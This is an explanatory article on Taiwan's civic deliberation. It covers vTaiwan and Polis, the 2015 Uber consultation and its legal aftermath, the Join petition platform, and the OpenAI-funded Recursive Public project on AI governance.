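# Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and its public deliberation on AI: from vTaiwan and Join to the 2024 citizens' assembly

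## How vTaiwan worked, and what it did about Uber

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) opened in August 2022. Its first minister, the programmer Audrey Tang, explained in *Speech at LSE IDEAS* that it brings together democratic participation, the digital industries and cybersecurity in one ministry. In 2023 and 2024 moda invited members of the public to deliberate on how to govern AI. Writers usually present that work as the continuation of a decade of Taiwanese civic technology, the software and procedures that volunteers and officials built so that citizens could take part in public decisions. The most famous product of that decade is vTaiwan, a consultation process that combines online opinion mapping with public meetings. Its most famous case is the 2015 consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber.

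vTaiwan grew out of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a volunteer community that builds open-source tools for public life. It began in 2012, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, when a group of citizens lost patience with how little the government disclosed about its economic plans and built shadow versions of official websites. Anyone who changed "gov" to "g0v" in an official web address landed on the volunteers' version, with its data and charts. Two years later g0v played a leading part in the Sunflower Movement. In March and April 2014 students and activists occupied parliament for about three weeks to stop President Ma Ying-jeou's government from rushing through a trade agreement with China. They succeeded, and the government, short of public trust, went looking for help from the people who had embarrassed it. At a g0v hackathon in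 December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, asked for volunteers to build what Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) quotes as "a platform for rational discussion and deliberation of policy issues" open to the whole nation.

Tang had helped with the livestreams during the occupation. Tang recalls that the cabinet took Tang on at the end of that year as a "reverse mentor", a young activist advising older ministers. Tsai Ing-wen, who won the presidency in 2016, made Tang digital minister, and Tang headed moda from 2022.

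### The four stages

Participedia divides the vTaiwan process into four stages, proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation, and a case can return to an earlier stage. Proposals come up at a weekly meeting of programmers, civil servants, lawyers, journalists and students. A case goes ahead only if the responsible government body agrees to discuss it and a volunteer facilitator adopts it, so officials can veto a case from the start.

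The opinion stage takes about a month. Organisers publish background papers and a glossary, send out questionnaires, and ask each recipient who else should receive one. They then let anyone vote and comment on the question online. In the reflection stage, officials, experts and interested parties meet in person while others watch a livestream and post comments. In the legislation stage, participants and officials turn the result into a guideline, a policy or a draft bill for parliament.

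vTaiwan aims throughout for "rough consensus", a term from internet engineering for a result that nearly all groups can accept, though not everyone agrees. No final vote establishes it. After the opinion stage, it is the set of statements that found support in every camp, and these set the agenda for the meeting. After the meeting, it is whatever the participants and officials judge that people can live with.

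### How Polis finds agreement

The online part runs on Polis, software that a small team in Seattle began developing in 2012. A moderator poses a question and usually adds a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They may also write new statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to each other. Tang said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that this removes much of the motive for trolling.

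Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) set out the calculation in *Polis*. The software first builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

A table with a hundred columns is impossible to picture, so Polis applies principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, and keeps the top two. This produces a flat map where people who vote alike sit close together. Neither axis stands for a single statement, as the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* points out. A clustering method then divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that gives the tightest and best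 separated groups. The software doesn't analyze the text of the statements, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes.

The last step is a score for agreement across groups. For each group, Polis estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

(1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half where nobody has voted yet.

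Suppose there are two groups, one of 50 people and one of 10, and everyone votes. A statement supported by 45 people in the first group and 8 in the second scores 46/52 × 9/12, or about 0.66. A statement supported by all 50 in the first group but only 1 in the second scores 51/52 × 2/12, or about 0.16, even though overall support is similar, at 88% and 85%. A statement supported by all 50 and 4 of the 10 has more overall support than the first statement, at 90%, but scores only 0.41. A large group therefore cannot outvote a small one on this measure, but the ranking depends on how the clustering step divides people into groups.

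Small and colleagues published this formula six years after the Uber consultation, and they do not say whether Polis already computed the score in 2015. Polis now sends people the statements most likely to place them on the map or to build consensus, but they say it did not have this feature in 2015. The consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, did point users to a tab of opinions shared by people with different positions.

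### The Uber consultation of 2015

UberX, the service in dispute, let people carry paying passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. Taiwan's transport authorities had been fining the company and its drivers since September 2014. vTaiwan had previously relied on getting every domestic party into a working group, and Tang concluded that this would not work for Uber. The organisers wanted to reach the drivers directly, nearly all of whom had mobile phones.

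The organizers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider mix of people by region and gender. The question was whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental firms. On the consultation page, the organizers asked people to begin each statement with "I feel" and said the system was not meant for counting how many people held each view.

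In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng reconstructed the exercise day by day. The software found four opinion groups on 15 July, the first official day of voting, three the next day, and two by 17 July. The makers of Polis call these last two groups pro-Uber and anti-Uber. MIT Technology Review reported that the anti-Uber group was about twice the size of the pro-Uber group early on, but Moats and Tseng found more people in the pro-Uber group by mid-August. The statement that ended with the most disagree votes was that the government should simply shut Uber down and that citizens had no need to express an opinion.

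Moats and Tseng doubt that two camps were ever the right description. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the service and objected only to its legal status, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and local rules. The split also appeared slightly before the wave of plainly partisan statements, so showing people two camps may have encouraged them to write for one side. Moats and Tseng admit that they only suspect this, and their own map leaves out disagree votes, which may make the camps look closer than they were. But the figures from Small and colleagues are another reason to be cautious about the two camps. The main axis of the map, for or against Uber, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second axis for 6.2%, so the map did not show more than two thirds of the variation.

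Moderators also shaped the result. They wrote the first statements and reworded or removed others that were long, unclear or repetitive, leaving 98 of nearly 200.

Both camps nevertheless put safety first and wanted liability insurance and fair regulation. Both also valued flexible work, and ride-sharing as a way to reduce waste. One statement was that the government should use Uber's challenge to raise the quality of taxis until drivers and passengers enjoyed the same standard. It had 95% support, according to extracts from an article by Tang that Nishio collected in *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* MIT Technology Review counts seven statements that both camps supported, including one that drivers should be free to work for several fleets and platforms at once.

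Counts of participants vary with the source and with what is counted. Moats and Tseng's data include 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes each. Small and colleagues give "close to 2000" participants, of whom 1,238 remained after Polis dropped those with fewer than seven votes; this is the relevant figure for the opinion groups and their points of agreement. Shareable's article cites Tang's figure of 1,875 people who "attended" the later public meeting, mostly online, and puts participation in the survey at 3,000. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* reports more than 4,500 people voting on 145 opinions, without explaining either number. The larger totals may include visitors who never voted, or add the meeting's audience to the survey's.

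The meeting took place on the evening of 27 August 2015. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries met with transport scholars, taxi companies, the chairman of a Taipei taxi association and three Uber representatives. No one introduced themselves as an Uber driver. Almost a hundred people were watching online when the meeting began. Tang presented six joint recommendations from the survey and said that some contradicted each other.

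Each side then interpreted the consensus in its own favour. The transport ministry's representative argued that Uber set the prices, assigned the drivers and handled the payments, and so ran a taxi business in a market that already had too many taxis. Uber's representative described the company as a matchmaker and observed that both opinion groups wanted new regulation for a new trend. Both interpretations were reasonable, because the consultation had asked whether to legalise private cars for hire or force them to become taxis, and "fair regulation" was compatible with either.

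Uber agreed to give the government its insurance terms. Tang said in a talk on archive.tw that it had done this for no other country outside the United States. Uber also promised to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. The largest taxi fleet offered a better class of taxi if the government allowed prices to rise with demand, and the transport minister accepted.

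### What became of the consensus

Most accounts of the Uber case end with its success in 2016. On 23 May the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus, and from July it loosened the taxi rules. Taxis no longer had to be yellow, and higher-grade taxis could take bookings by app as long as they did not undercut existing fares.

UberX remained illegal but kept operating. Tang said it "did not yet meet these promises," referring to the demands that it pay tax, display its registration and prove its insurance. *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay* (Toh, 2016) reports that the company appealed to President Tsai in November 2016, although it had taken part in a national consultation on that question a year earlier.

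Parliament responded by amending the Highway Act. From 6 January 2017, the maximum fine for running an illegal taxi service rose to NT$25 million (about US$785,000) per offence, the highest in the world according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Runs Out of Gas in Taiwan*. The transport ministry counted NT$329 million in fines by 2 February, according to Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017). AmCham Taiwan puts the total at more than NT$1 billion by the time Uber suspended service on 10 February. "Our position has never been to chase Uber out," said Hu Ti-chi, a ministry official who had attended the 2015 meeting. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had backed Uber, blamed pressure from the taxi dispatch companies.

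It is still debatable whether the government carried out the consensus or abandoned it. Tseng (2022), who spent three months observing the digital minister's office, notes in *Algorithmic empowerment* that the transport ministry summed up its demands as tax, insurance and control. All three had support across the groups. Tseng objects that the ministry took only the parts that suited Uber's opponents, and that vTaiwan's moderators had made this easier by leaving the points of conflict out of what they presented to stakeholders. The transcript slightly weakens the second objection, because Uber's representative referred back to Tang's remarks on the gap between the two groups.

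Uber resumed service in April 2017 after two months away, as Toh (2017) reported in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*. It now worked through car-rental companies, which a rule allowed to supply cars with drivers, the Taipei Times explained. In 2018 a court cancelled more than NT$30 million of the old fines because the national highway authority had imposed them when only the city of Taipei had the power to do so.

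The government moved against the rental arrangement in 2019 with a new transport rule, Article 103-1. Uber said the rule would devastate its operation and its rental partners, and complained that a week after the announcement the authorities had not responded to its calls for open dialogue. Both taxi and Uber drivers protested in the streets of Taipei in 2018 and 2019. Uber eventually gave way and, in Tang's account, now operates as a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the metered fare.

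So the points of consensus about improving taxis became law, and taxis could be other colours, take bookings by app and charge more when demand rose. Tang adds that the same reform lets carers in rural areas form co-operatives and carry passengers for pay. Most of the tax, insurance and registration duties demanded of Uber already applied to taxi firms, and Uber became subject to them by becoming one. The points in Uber's favour had less effect on the rules. Part-time drivers in private cars, whose flexible work both camps had valued, got no legal category of their own. Accounts of the new rules mention no right for drivers to join several platforms, although Tang notes that some taxi companies now take bookings through the Uber app.

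### vTaiwan's record

By August 2018 vTaiwan had listed 26 cases on its website and claimed that 80% of them, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action". vTaiwan (2023) has since weakened the claim, citing more than 28 cases and "some decisive government action" on its site. Participedia makes a much stronger claim, that the government carried out over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals.

Government "action" can include a bill that never became law. The laws credited to vTaiwan include one on closely held companies, which Nesta lists among its achievements, and one that allows small financial-technology experiments outside the normal rules. In the spring of 2016, about 450 people worked out a compromise on online alcohol sales, under which buyers would pay by credit card and collect their bottles at convenience stores. The government sent a bill to parliament within weeks, but the new Tsai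 administration withdrew all pending bills, and this one was never reintroduced.

The figure of 200,000 participants often given for vTaiwan matches the size of its mailing list in 2020. Participedia reports between 350 and 2,300 participants per online discussion, and 28 discussions at the upper limit would total only about 64,000.

Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018 and later said that nobody had used it for a major decision since that year. Both this and the 80% claim can be true, because nearly all the cases predate 2018. The count rose only from 26 to "more than 28" in five years. Hsu had been on the losing side over Uber and sat in opposition, but Karen Yu, a legislator from the governing party, also said in 2018 that vTaiwan was not a government priority and had nearly ended at times.

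Hsu's explanation was that the government had no obligation to adopt what vTaiwan recommended. Sources disagree on how far the government was bound. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says in *vTaiwan* that the relevant officials must take part. Bertelsmann Stiftung says the government can refuse to discuss an issue there, and MIT Technology Review says it need not heed the outcome. The early promise to adopt each point of consensus or explain why not was a political commitment that lasted only as long as ministers chose to keep it. The Tsai administration also confined vTaiwan to digital matters and backed Join, the government's own petition platform, which, Tseng writes, left vTaiwan with few resources.

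Beth Noveck, who directed the Governance Lab at New York University, has followed the project for years. In 2018 she called it a step in the right direction and far more institutionalised than its counterparts abroad. She later concluded, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, that early success had not led to lasting impact. She did not think Taiwan was unusual in this. Of the 28,000 proposals that Madrid residents had submitted on their city's platform since 2015, one had become policy.

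vTaiwan still exists. In 2023 it took part in a project on AI funded by OpenAI, and since 2024 it has held a series of meetings on social issues. By 2025, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, it had five to seven active volunteers, no direct government support and about 50 participants per event, most of them well educated and between 20 and 40 years old. The volunteers use language models to summarise opinions, with mixed results. At an event on online fraud, a model that was supposed to soften people's wording replaced a Mandarin term that can mean either a driver or someone who withdraws stolen money with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the participants.

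vTaiwan still has some influence. The National Human Rights Commission included part of its feedback in recommendations on a draft AI law. On the fraud law, the volunteers secured a follow-up meeting, planned for October 2025, by collecting the required signatures for a petition on Join.

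## Join, the government's petition platform

vTaiwan's volunteers filed that petition on Join, a government website. The National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, has run it since 2015. People use it to petition ministries, comment on draft rules and follow the progress of government projects.

Join came out of the same crisis as vTaiwan. In the summer of 2014, a few months after the occupation of parliament, the cabinet held a series of conferences with citizens. One resulting agreement was that the government should build a permanent online platform with a petition procedure. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) gives the fullest account in English of what followed. The account is not neutral, since Lin co-founded the government office that designed much of the system.

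Join introduced policy consultation on 10 February 2015, project tracking on 31 March and petitions on 10 September, according to *Public Policy Online Participation Platform* (2017), a set of records on the government's open-data site. The tracking pages show each agency's main projects in charts, with data for the past five years.

Consultation matters most to businesses and lobby groups. The American Chamber of Commerce had asked for a single website where anyone could comment on draft rules from any ministry, and AmCham Taiwan's *Make Full Use of Join.gov.tw* (2017) welcomed Join as that website. Ministries post draft laws and regulations there, usually for 60 days. Afterwards they must explain whether they adopted the public's suggestions and why, unless they already gave a full answer during the comment period. The explanation is due on the day the ministry issues a regulation, or within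 ten working days of the cabinet sending a bill to parliament. It may be on another website. Under the Finance Ministry's staff instructions, *預告期間回應表及綜整回應表登載參與平臺眾開講作業流程* (2024), staff post a link on Join to a table on the ministry's own website.

A consultation in early 2020 gives some idea of what comments can achieve. The government was writing a national plan for open government, and the public submitted 22 proposals through Join in two weeks. A meeting chaired by Tang and the head of the National Development Council sorted them that September, according to the Executive Yuan's minutes (2020). Seven were added to the discussion of commitments the government had already drafted, and seven became new commitments. The meeting rejected another seven because existing policy covered them or private groups were better placed to lead, and postponed the last, which concerned procedure.

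moda has used the same function. For its policy on public code, meaning source code that public bodies develop and share, it opened a discussion on Join and held three public symposiums alongside it, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Promotes Public Code, Gathers Suggestions, and Launches Symposium Series*.

### From petition to answer

Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, set the procedure for petitions in its 2015 *Directions for Implementing Online Participation in Public Policy*, which it amended in April 2018. Any citizen or permanent resident may file a petition after confirming a phone number and an email address. The rules set no minimum age.

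The petition must concern something the cabinet or its agencies control, which excludes matters controlled by the president's office, parliament or local government. It may not concern defence, foreign affairs, relations with China, a case before the courts, or a bill the cabinet has already sent to parliament. These rules would bar a petition about the trade agreement with China that set off the Sunflower Movement, even though the movement helped bring about the platform.

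The National Development Council normally checks a petition within three working days and assigns it to the responsible agencies. The petitioner then has 60 days to collect 5,000 signatures. Signatories confirm a mobile number once and cannot withdraw their signatures. The council suspends filing and signing in the 60 days before a national election.

Once a petition reaches 5,000 signatures, the responsible agency has two months to answer. It can take up to two more if it explains the delay on Join. It must ask the petitioner what he or she wants, and it may call a meeting and invite the petitioner to speak. The agency must publish its answer on Join, giving its decision, such as full or partial acceptance or rejection, and the reasons. Nobody may then file another petition on the same matter for six months.

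The threshold was still 5,000 in the summer of 2026, when a civil servant's petition passed it. The petitioner wanted the government to abolish a travel card for civil servants and to pay them in cash, with no conditions on spending, for leave they were unable to take. The head of the personnel agency promised an answer within the deadline and agreed to study the idea, Chin (2026) reported in *公務員看過來！國旅卡有望廢除？*

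### Participation officers and collaborative meetings

At first the government formed a new team for each petition that needed an answer. Staff had little time for the work and rarely stayed with it, so what they learned from one case was lost by the next. Many petitions also needed several ministries to act together, and the procedure did not provide for that.

Tang's office proposed a permanent network instead. In November 2016 Premier Lin Chuan told every agency to appoint at least one participation officer, a civil servant who handles petitions and brings the public and officials together to discuss them. The role was modeled on the liaison officers that ministries already had for dealing with parliament. The government hired nobody new, and the network eventually covered 32 ministries.

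The officers meet every month and vote on which petitions deserve a collaborative meeting, a one-day workshop for petitioners, officials and others with a stake. They can also put forward problems from their own ministries. Preparing a workshop takes one to three months, during which the responsible officer interviews the petitioner and the other parties, gathers the facts and holds preliminary meetings. Participants present their views in the morning and work in small groups after lunch. The organisers usually stream the proceedings and publish a transcript, though Berman and colleagues concede that a live audience can tempt people to perform for it.

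The government held 80 of these meetings between Join's launch and December 2020. In the same period, 210 petitions passed the threshold. Some of the meetings dealt with ministries' own proposals, so most successful petitions probably got a written answer but no meeting.

### The tax software and the plastic straws

The best-known case began during the 2017 tax season, when a user interface designer filed a petition calling the government's tax-filing software "explosively user-hostile". The finance ministry's participation officer brought the petition to the monthly meeting. Berman and colleagues do not say how many people signed it.

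Participants in the first workshop found that the software was old and full of jargon, and that people often discovered halfway through that they needed more documents. In three more workshops over the next four months, taxpayers, officials, designers and the ministry's IT contractors built mock-ups out of cut paper. Volunteer designers and engineers turned these into working prototypes, and the contractor rebuilt the system from the final design.

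The government replaced the national tax-filing software within about a year of a complaint about it, and the new version opened just before the 2018 tax season. In a poll by Trade-Van Information Services, 77% of people who filed online finished within 20 minutes. Berman and colleagues write that filing had previously taken hours, but they cite no comparable poll for the old software, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

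It helped that hardly anyone had a reason to defend the old software, but a petition from the same summer to ban single-use utensils threatened people's livelihoods. It passed 5,000 signatures, and officials preparing the workshop discovered that the petitioner was a 16-year-old who had written it for a civics class. Manufacturers also attended, and explained that they had entered the business when hepatitis B was widespread and disposable utensils protected public health. They were now looking for new materials, and in the afternoon participants discussed alternative materials for straws.

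In June 2018 the environment agency published a draft rule, and from July 2019 about 8,000 businesses and institutions could no longer give plastic straws to customers eating in. The estimated saving was 100 million straws a year. The ban was much narrower than the petitioner had asked for, as it did not cover other utensils or takeaway drinks.

### How many petitions succeed

Few petitions receive an official answer. People had filed 9,228 by the end of 2020, of which 210 (2.3%) had passed the threshold. Bertelsmann Stiftung gives 289 out of 13,853 (2.1%) by June 2022. These totals imply that only about 1.7% of the petitions filed in the year and a half between them succeeded.

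Neither set of figures shows how many petitions the government adopted. In *公共政策網路參與平臺民眾提議成案之特性與政府回應之分析*, a master's thesis based on case records and interviews, Cheng (2018) found that ministries had rejected many of the petitions that reached 5,000 signatures. Cheng also found that a longer response time helped change officials' minds. Officials may have used the time to reconsider, but ministries already inclined to agree may also have been more willing to ask for an extension. Cheng wanted clearer screening of petitions and a more consistent procedure for answering them.

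Tang has said that more than half of Taiwan's 23 million people have visited Join, but regular users are a narrower group. In the National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of registered members, 82.6% were between 20 and 49 years old, 75.6% had a university degree and 78.3% lived in one of the large municipalities. Nearly 82% had visited ten times or fewer, so most people seem to come for one cause and then leave.

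Organised groups also have an advantage. Lin, Wang and Wang (2020), in *影響臺灣電子提案通過成案門檻之因素*, examined which of 504 petitions from 2016 reached the threshold. Petitions backed by an interest group reached it more often, while those whose costs would fall on a wide range of people reached it less often. Lin, Wang and Wang advise petitioners to ally with an interest group. This is sensible, but it suggests that a channel meant for ordinary citizens partly reproduces the influence such groups already have.

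Bertelsmann Stiftung considers the threshold too low and points out that Latvia, a far smaller country, requires 10,000 signatures on its public platform. It argues that a low threshold can let a petition qualify with support from only one kind of person. But about 98% of petitions already miss the current threshold, and raising it would favour organised groups further.

The more serious criticism is that a ministry must answer a petition but need not act on it. Officials have a case for keeping it that way. Berman and colleagues note that officials who deal with online participation often find the public's demands unrealistic, for instance because people overestimate how much money is available. The researchers recommend more contact between officials and the public, so that each learns what the other knows. Only the collaborative meetings offer much of this contact. Bertelsmann Stiftung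 finds the official answers generally thorough and genuine, but sees little real discussion in the petition process.

Join obliges the state to answer petitions, but its petition process has no step for finding agreement between opposing camps. This is its main difference from vTaiwan, which looked for proposals that both camps could accept and then depended on ministers' goodwill to carry them out. Opponents of a Join petition can leave comments, but only signatures in favour count, so 5,000 signatures could come from one side of a bitter dispute. The participation officers have sometimes used vTaiwan's methods to look for agreement. In 2019, for example, they used Polis and a workshop to plan a single permit system for mountain hikers.

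### AI and online fraud

In AI policy, Join has mostly been a place for public comment. The government published its draft AI Basic Act, a framework law on AI, for public comment on 15 July 2024, and the cabinet approved it on 28 August 2025, according to a science official's report, *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (Wang, 2025). Wang does not name the website that took the comments, but under the cabinet's rules it should have been Join, with at least 60 days for the public to respond. vTaiwan presented its views on AI governance to the National Human Rights Commission in March 2025, about six months after a 60-day period would have closed. Tang describes an "internal Join" where civil servants can discuss new problems, including how AI will affect public-sector jobs.

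vTaiwan used Join differently for online fraud. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law in July 2024, and that December vTaiwan's volunteers discussed whether the law's new powers endangered human rights, a concern they thought the public debate had neglected. They then filed a petition on Join, which passed the threshold. People Powered reports that some members of the governing party took an interest, and that the follow-up meeting in October 2025 was meant to gather more opinions and refine the policy.

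It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it decided. The cabinet approved amendments to the law on 13 November 2025, and parliament passed them on 30 December. They increased the penalties for fraud and let prosecutors and courts have banks flag suspicious accounts, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025). Offenders who surrender and fully compensate their victims can get a shorter sentence. The petition came early enough to have had some influence, but harsher penalties and wider powers do little to address the volunteers' concern about human rights.

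## Recursive Public: the vTaiwan process applied to AI

By 2023 the Taiwanese government was sending vTaiwan few new cases, but that year vTaiwan's volunteers found another sponsor in OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In May OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test a democratic way of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by 20 October. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now", and cared more about improving the methods than about the answers.

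Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals from 113 countries applied. The ten winners had very different ideas of a democratic process. One team asked people to judge how an AI assistant should respond in particular situations, and planned to use the judgments as precedents, as courts do. Another built a chatbot that drew out people's values. A third drafted guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported.

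vTaiwan's entry was Recursive Public. Its partners were Chatham House, a London think tank, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation that works in the United States and Britain. This was a civil-society project, not one of moda's. In their grant application, vTaiwan and Chatham House contrasted their "non-governmental" approach with the deliberations on AI that another organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, was arranging in Taiwan. The project still had ties to the state. Shu Yang Lin, a member of the team, had co-founded a government office with Audrey Tang, and officials from agencies that deal with AI came to the project's one meeting in Taiwan.

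### One deliberation feeding the next

The name comes from C. Kelty, who in 2008 used "recursive publics" for groups that challenge existing powers by building working alternatives. In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) use "recursion" more literally, to mean that the results of one deliberation become the input of the next, across groups and over time. Most consultations put one question to one group over one period and produce one result. The team argues that this does not suit AI, because the technology keeps raising new questions. In their design, if a broad discussion reveals a dispute, a second group takes it up. Language models then summarise the second group's conclusions for the first group, for other groups, and for the company or regulator that has to decide.

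The team recruited an international cohort of 528 people, a youth cohort of 327 and a Taiwanese cohort of 212. These add up to 1,067, but Devine and colleagues report that "700+" people took part in the online consultations, so up to a third may have signed up without voting.

The international cohort set the agenda. Its question, according to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), was what should come first as humanity develops and deploys AI. The discussion ran on Polis, as in vTaiwan, and started from statements the team had written. The team removed harmful or irrelevant statements and logged these decisions.

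The other two cohorts held a "deep dive" into a single issue. They discussed what principles AI should follow where human rights meet local laws and customs, for example on women's or LGBTQ rights, and whether its answers should vary from place to place.

The design called for the deep dive to take up a dispute that the agenda-setting had revealed. But OpenAI had published this question, in almost the same words, in its call for applications, and vTaiwan and Chatham House picked it from the list before any participant voted. The pilot therefore did not test the most important step, using the results of one stage to choose the topic of the next. It came closest in Taiwan, where the online results supplied the themes for a meeting of about 40 people, after which another 36 people added their opinions online. Devine and colleagues say that a real test of recursion would need more time.

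### Grouping ideas instead of people

Polis sorts people by how they vote, which works best when a question splits them into camps. The agenda question was so open that the map of participants had no clear shape. The question also drew 389 statements, too many for a policymaker to read. The team therefore added Talk to the City, software from the AI Objectives Institute that sorts the statements themselves.

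Talk to the City uses a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, to extract the main arguments from what people wrote and put them in a uniform style. It then converts each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Other algorithms use these lists to place the arguments on a two-dimensional map and group them into clusters. Finally, a language model writes a label and summary for each cluster.

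Polis groups people who vote alike, even if one writes only about energy and the other only about privacy. Talk to the City clusters statements by subject, so it separates these two people's statements and can put opposing proposals together. The project's cluster on international governance, for example, contained proposals for both a permanent global forum on AI, which participants supported, and a world government, which they rejected. Talk to the City therefore cannot detect agreement by itself, and the team had to combine its clusters with the votes from Polis.

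The team settled on nine clusters. The software labelled two of them "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation", so an analyst read the statements and renamed them. The first was about the energy and materials that AI uses, and the second was about using AI to protect nature. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that another analyst might have described the clusters differently.

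A statement appeared on this map if it received more than five votes and at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, so five matching votes out of six were enough. Of the 389 statements, 250 met both conditions. The team reported broad agreement on digital rights, the concentration of power and AI's environmental harms, and more division over geopolitics, security and international governance. But the 75% rule had already removed the most divisive statements, so even the "divisive" clusters contained only statements on which large majorities gave the same answer.

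### What the cohorts agreed on

| Deliberation | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cohort, agenda | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Youth cohort, deep dive | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
| Taiwanese cohort, deep dive | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |

The number of youth statements is uncertain because Devine and colleagues give it as 51 in their summary and 59 later. Of the 59, 54 received at least ten votes.

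They explain the gap by saying that people agree on broad questions about AI but stop agreeing as the decision gets narrower. The agenda statements support the first half of this explanation. Participants voted 77 to 3 that people need education about the benefits and limits of generative AI, and 83 to 4 that civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers should all have a part in global regulation. Both statements are hard to object to, and neither settles who pays or who makes the final decision. At the grant winners' demo day, which OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) records, the team reported much more division over agenda statements about the pursuit of superintelligence and whether to focus on existential risk.

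Breadth cannot be the only explanation, though, because the youth and Taiwanese cohorts discussed the same issue but agreed at very different rates. The youth cohort was spread around the world, while the Taiwanese participants lived under one legal system and may have pictured the same cases. The Taiwanese discussion also covered more general matters, such as privacy.

The youth figure also seems to count only statements that people supported. The cohort voted 195 to 74 against ChatGPT following a country's laws even where the country does not respect human rights, and 207 to 55 against giving different answers on women's rights in different countries. Devine and colleagues list both as signs of division, but 72% and 79% of those who took a side rejected them, and on the map of ideas a large majority against a statement counted as consensus. Opinion was much closer on whether AI tools in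 very religious countries should reflect religious traditions, with 144 in favour and 106 against. The young participants seem to have accepted some adaptation to local culture, but not at the expense of basic rights.

The team's analysts described the youth cohort as split about evenly between universal principles and local adaptation. The team then gave the results to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which sorted the statements into three themes: universal principles, adaptation to local context, and careful regulation. Devine and colleagues found that Claude's summary closely matched their analysts'. Claude's vote counts are less reliable. It reported 104 "disagree" votes for the adaptation theme, the most of the three, but the statement about following local laws alone had 195, so the counts cannot be totals for each theme.

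The meeting in Taiwan included indigenous people, recent immigrants and public officials. Most agreed that data and privacy rules needed updating because of AI, but they argued over how far companies may go in using data. Most also agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased or discriminatory, but they did not settle who should. They disagreed about whether AI models should adapt their answers to local conditions, though most wanted users to be able to switch between versions.

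### Who took part

The team found its international participants through a website, social media, personal contacts and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders. Chatham House approached its own global youth network for the youth cohort. The international cohort came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK, about 65% were male and 52% worked in or around AI. Its votes show what people already interested in AI could agree on, but they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Devine and colleagues conclude that "a significant proportion of the general public" wants to take part in governing AI, but a project whose participants volunteered cannot establish this.

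The team followed vTaiwan's principle of including the relevant voices, as in the Uber consultation, rather than seeking a representative sample. vTaiwan and Chatham House also told OpenAI that they preferred people with experience because newcomers often lack the skills to deliberate well in a short project. OpenAI funded them even though its own definition of a democratic process called for a "broadly representative group".

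The principle is reasonable when organisers can name the parties to a dispute, as they could for taxis in Taiwan. That is much harder for an AI system that people use worldwide. The people with most at stake in the deep-dive question include women and LGBTQ people in countries that restrict their rights, but the team published no figures on how many of them took part.

### No decision at the end

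Devine and colleagues acknowledge where they departed from vTaiwan. Some cohorts had fewer stages than a vTaiwan case, and only the Taiwanese cohort met in person. The most important difference was that nobody had to make a decision at the end. In vTaiwan, by their account, Taiwan's parliament had usually done so.

vTaiwan's results did not bind the government, but officials had agreed to discuss each case, whereas OpenAI had made no commitment about any of Recursive Public's answers. vTaiwan and Chatham House had warned in their application that the lack of an official outcome might discourage people from taking part. For a follow-up, the team proposed bringing together a few selected groups to consider one concrete decision at an AI company and giving them limited power over it.

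### What OpenAI did with the ten projects

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) lists Recursive Public as one of three projects designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. OpenAI also noted that the project's participants were wary of giving AI systems and their developers too much influence over democratic institutions. Many teams in the program found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, which strengthens the case for repeated deliberation. Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which is a reason for caution about results from online volunteers.

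OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and promised pilots that would use the grant winners' prototypes. The team's first large result came in August 2025. Two of its core contributors, Tyna Eloundou and Sandhini Agarwal, had helped write the original call for applications.

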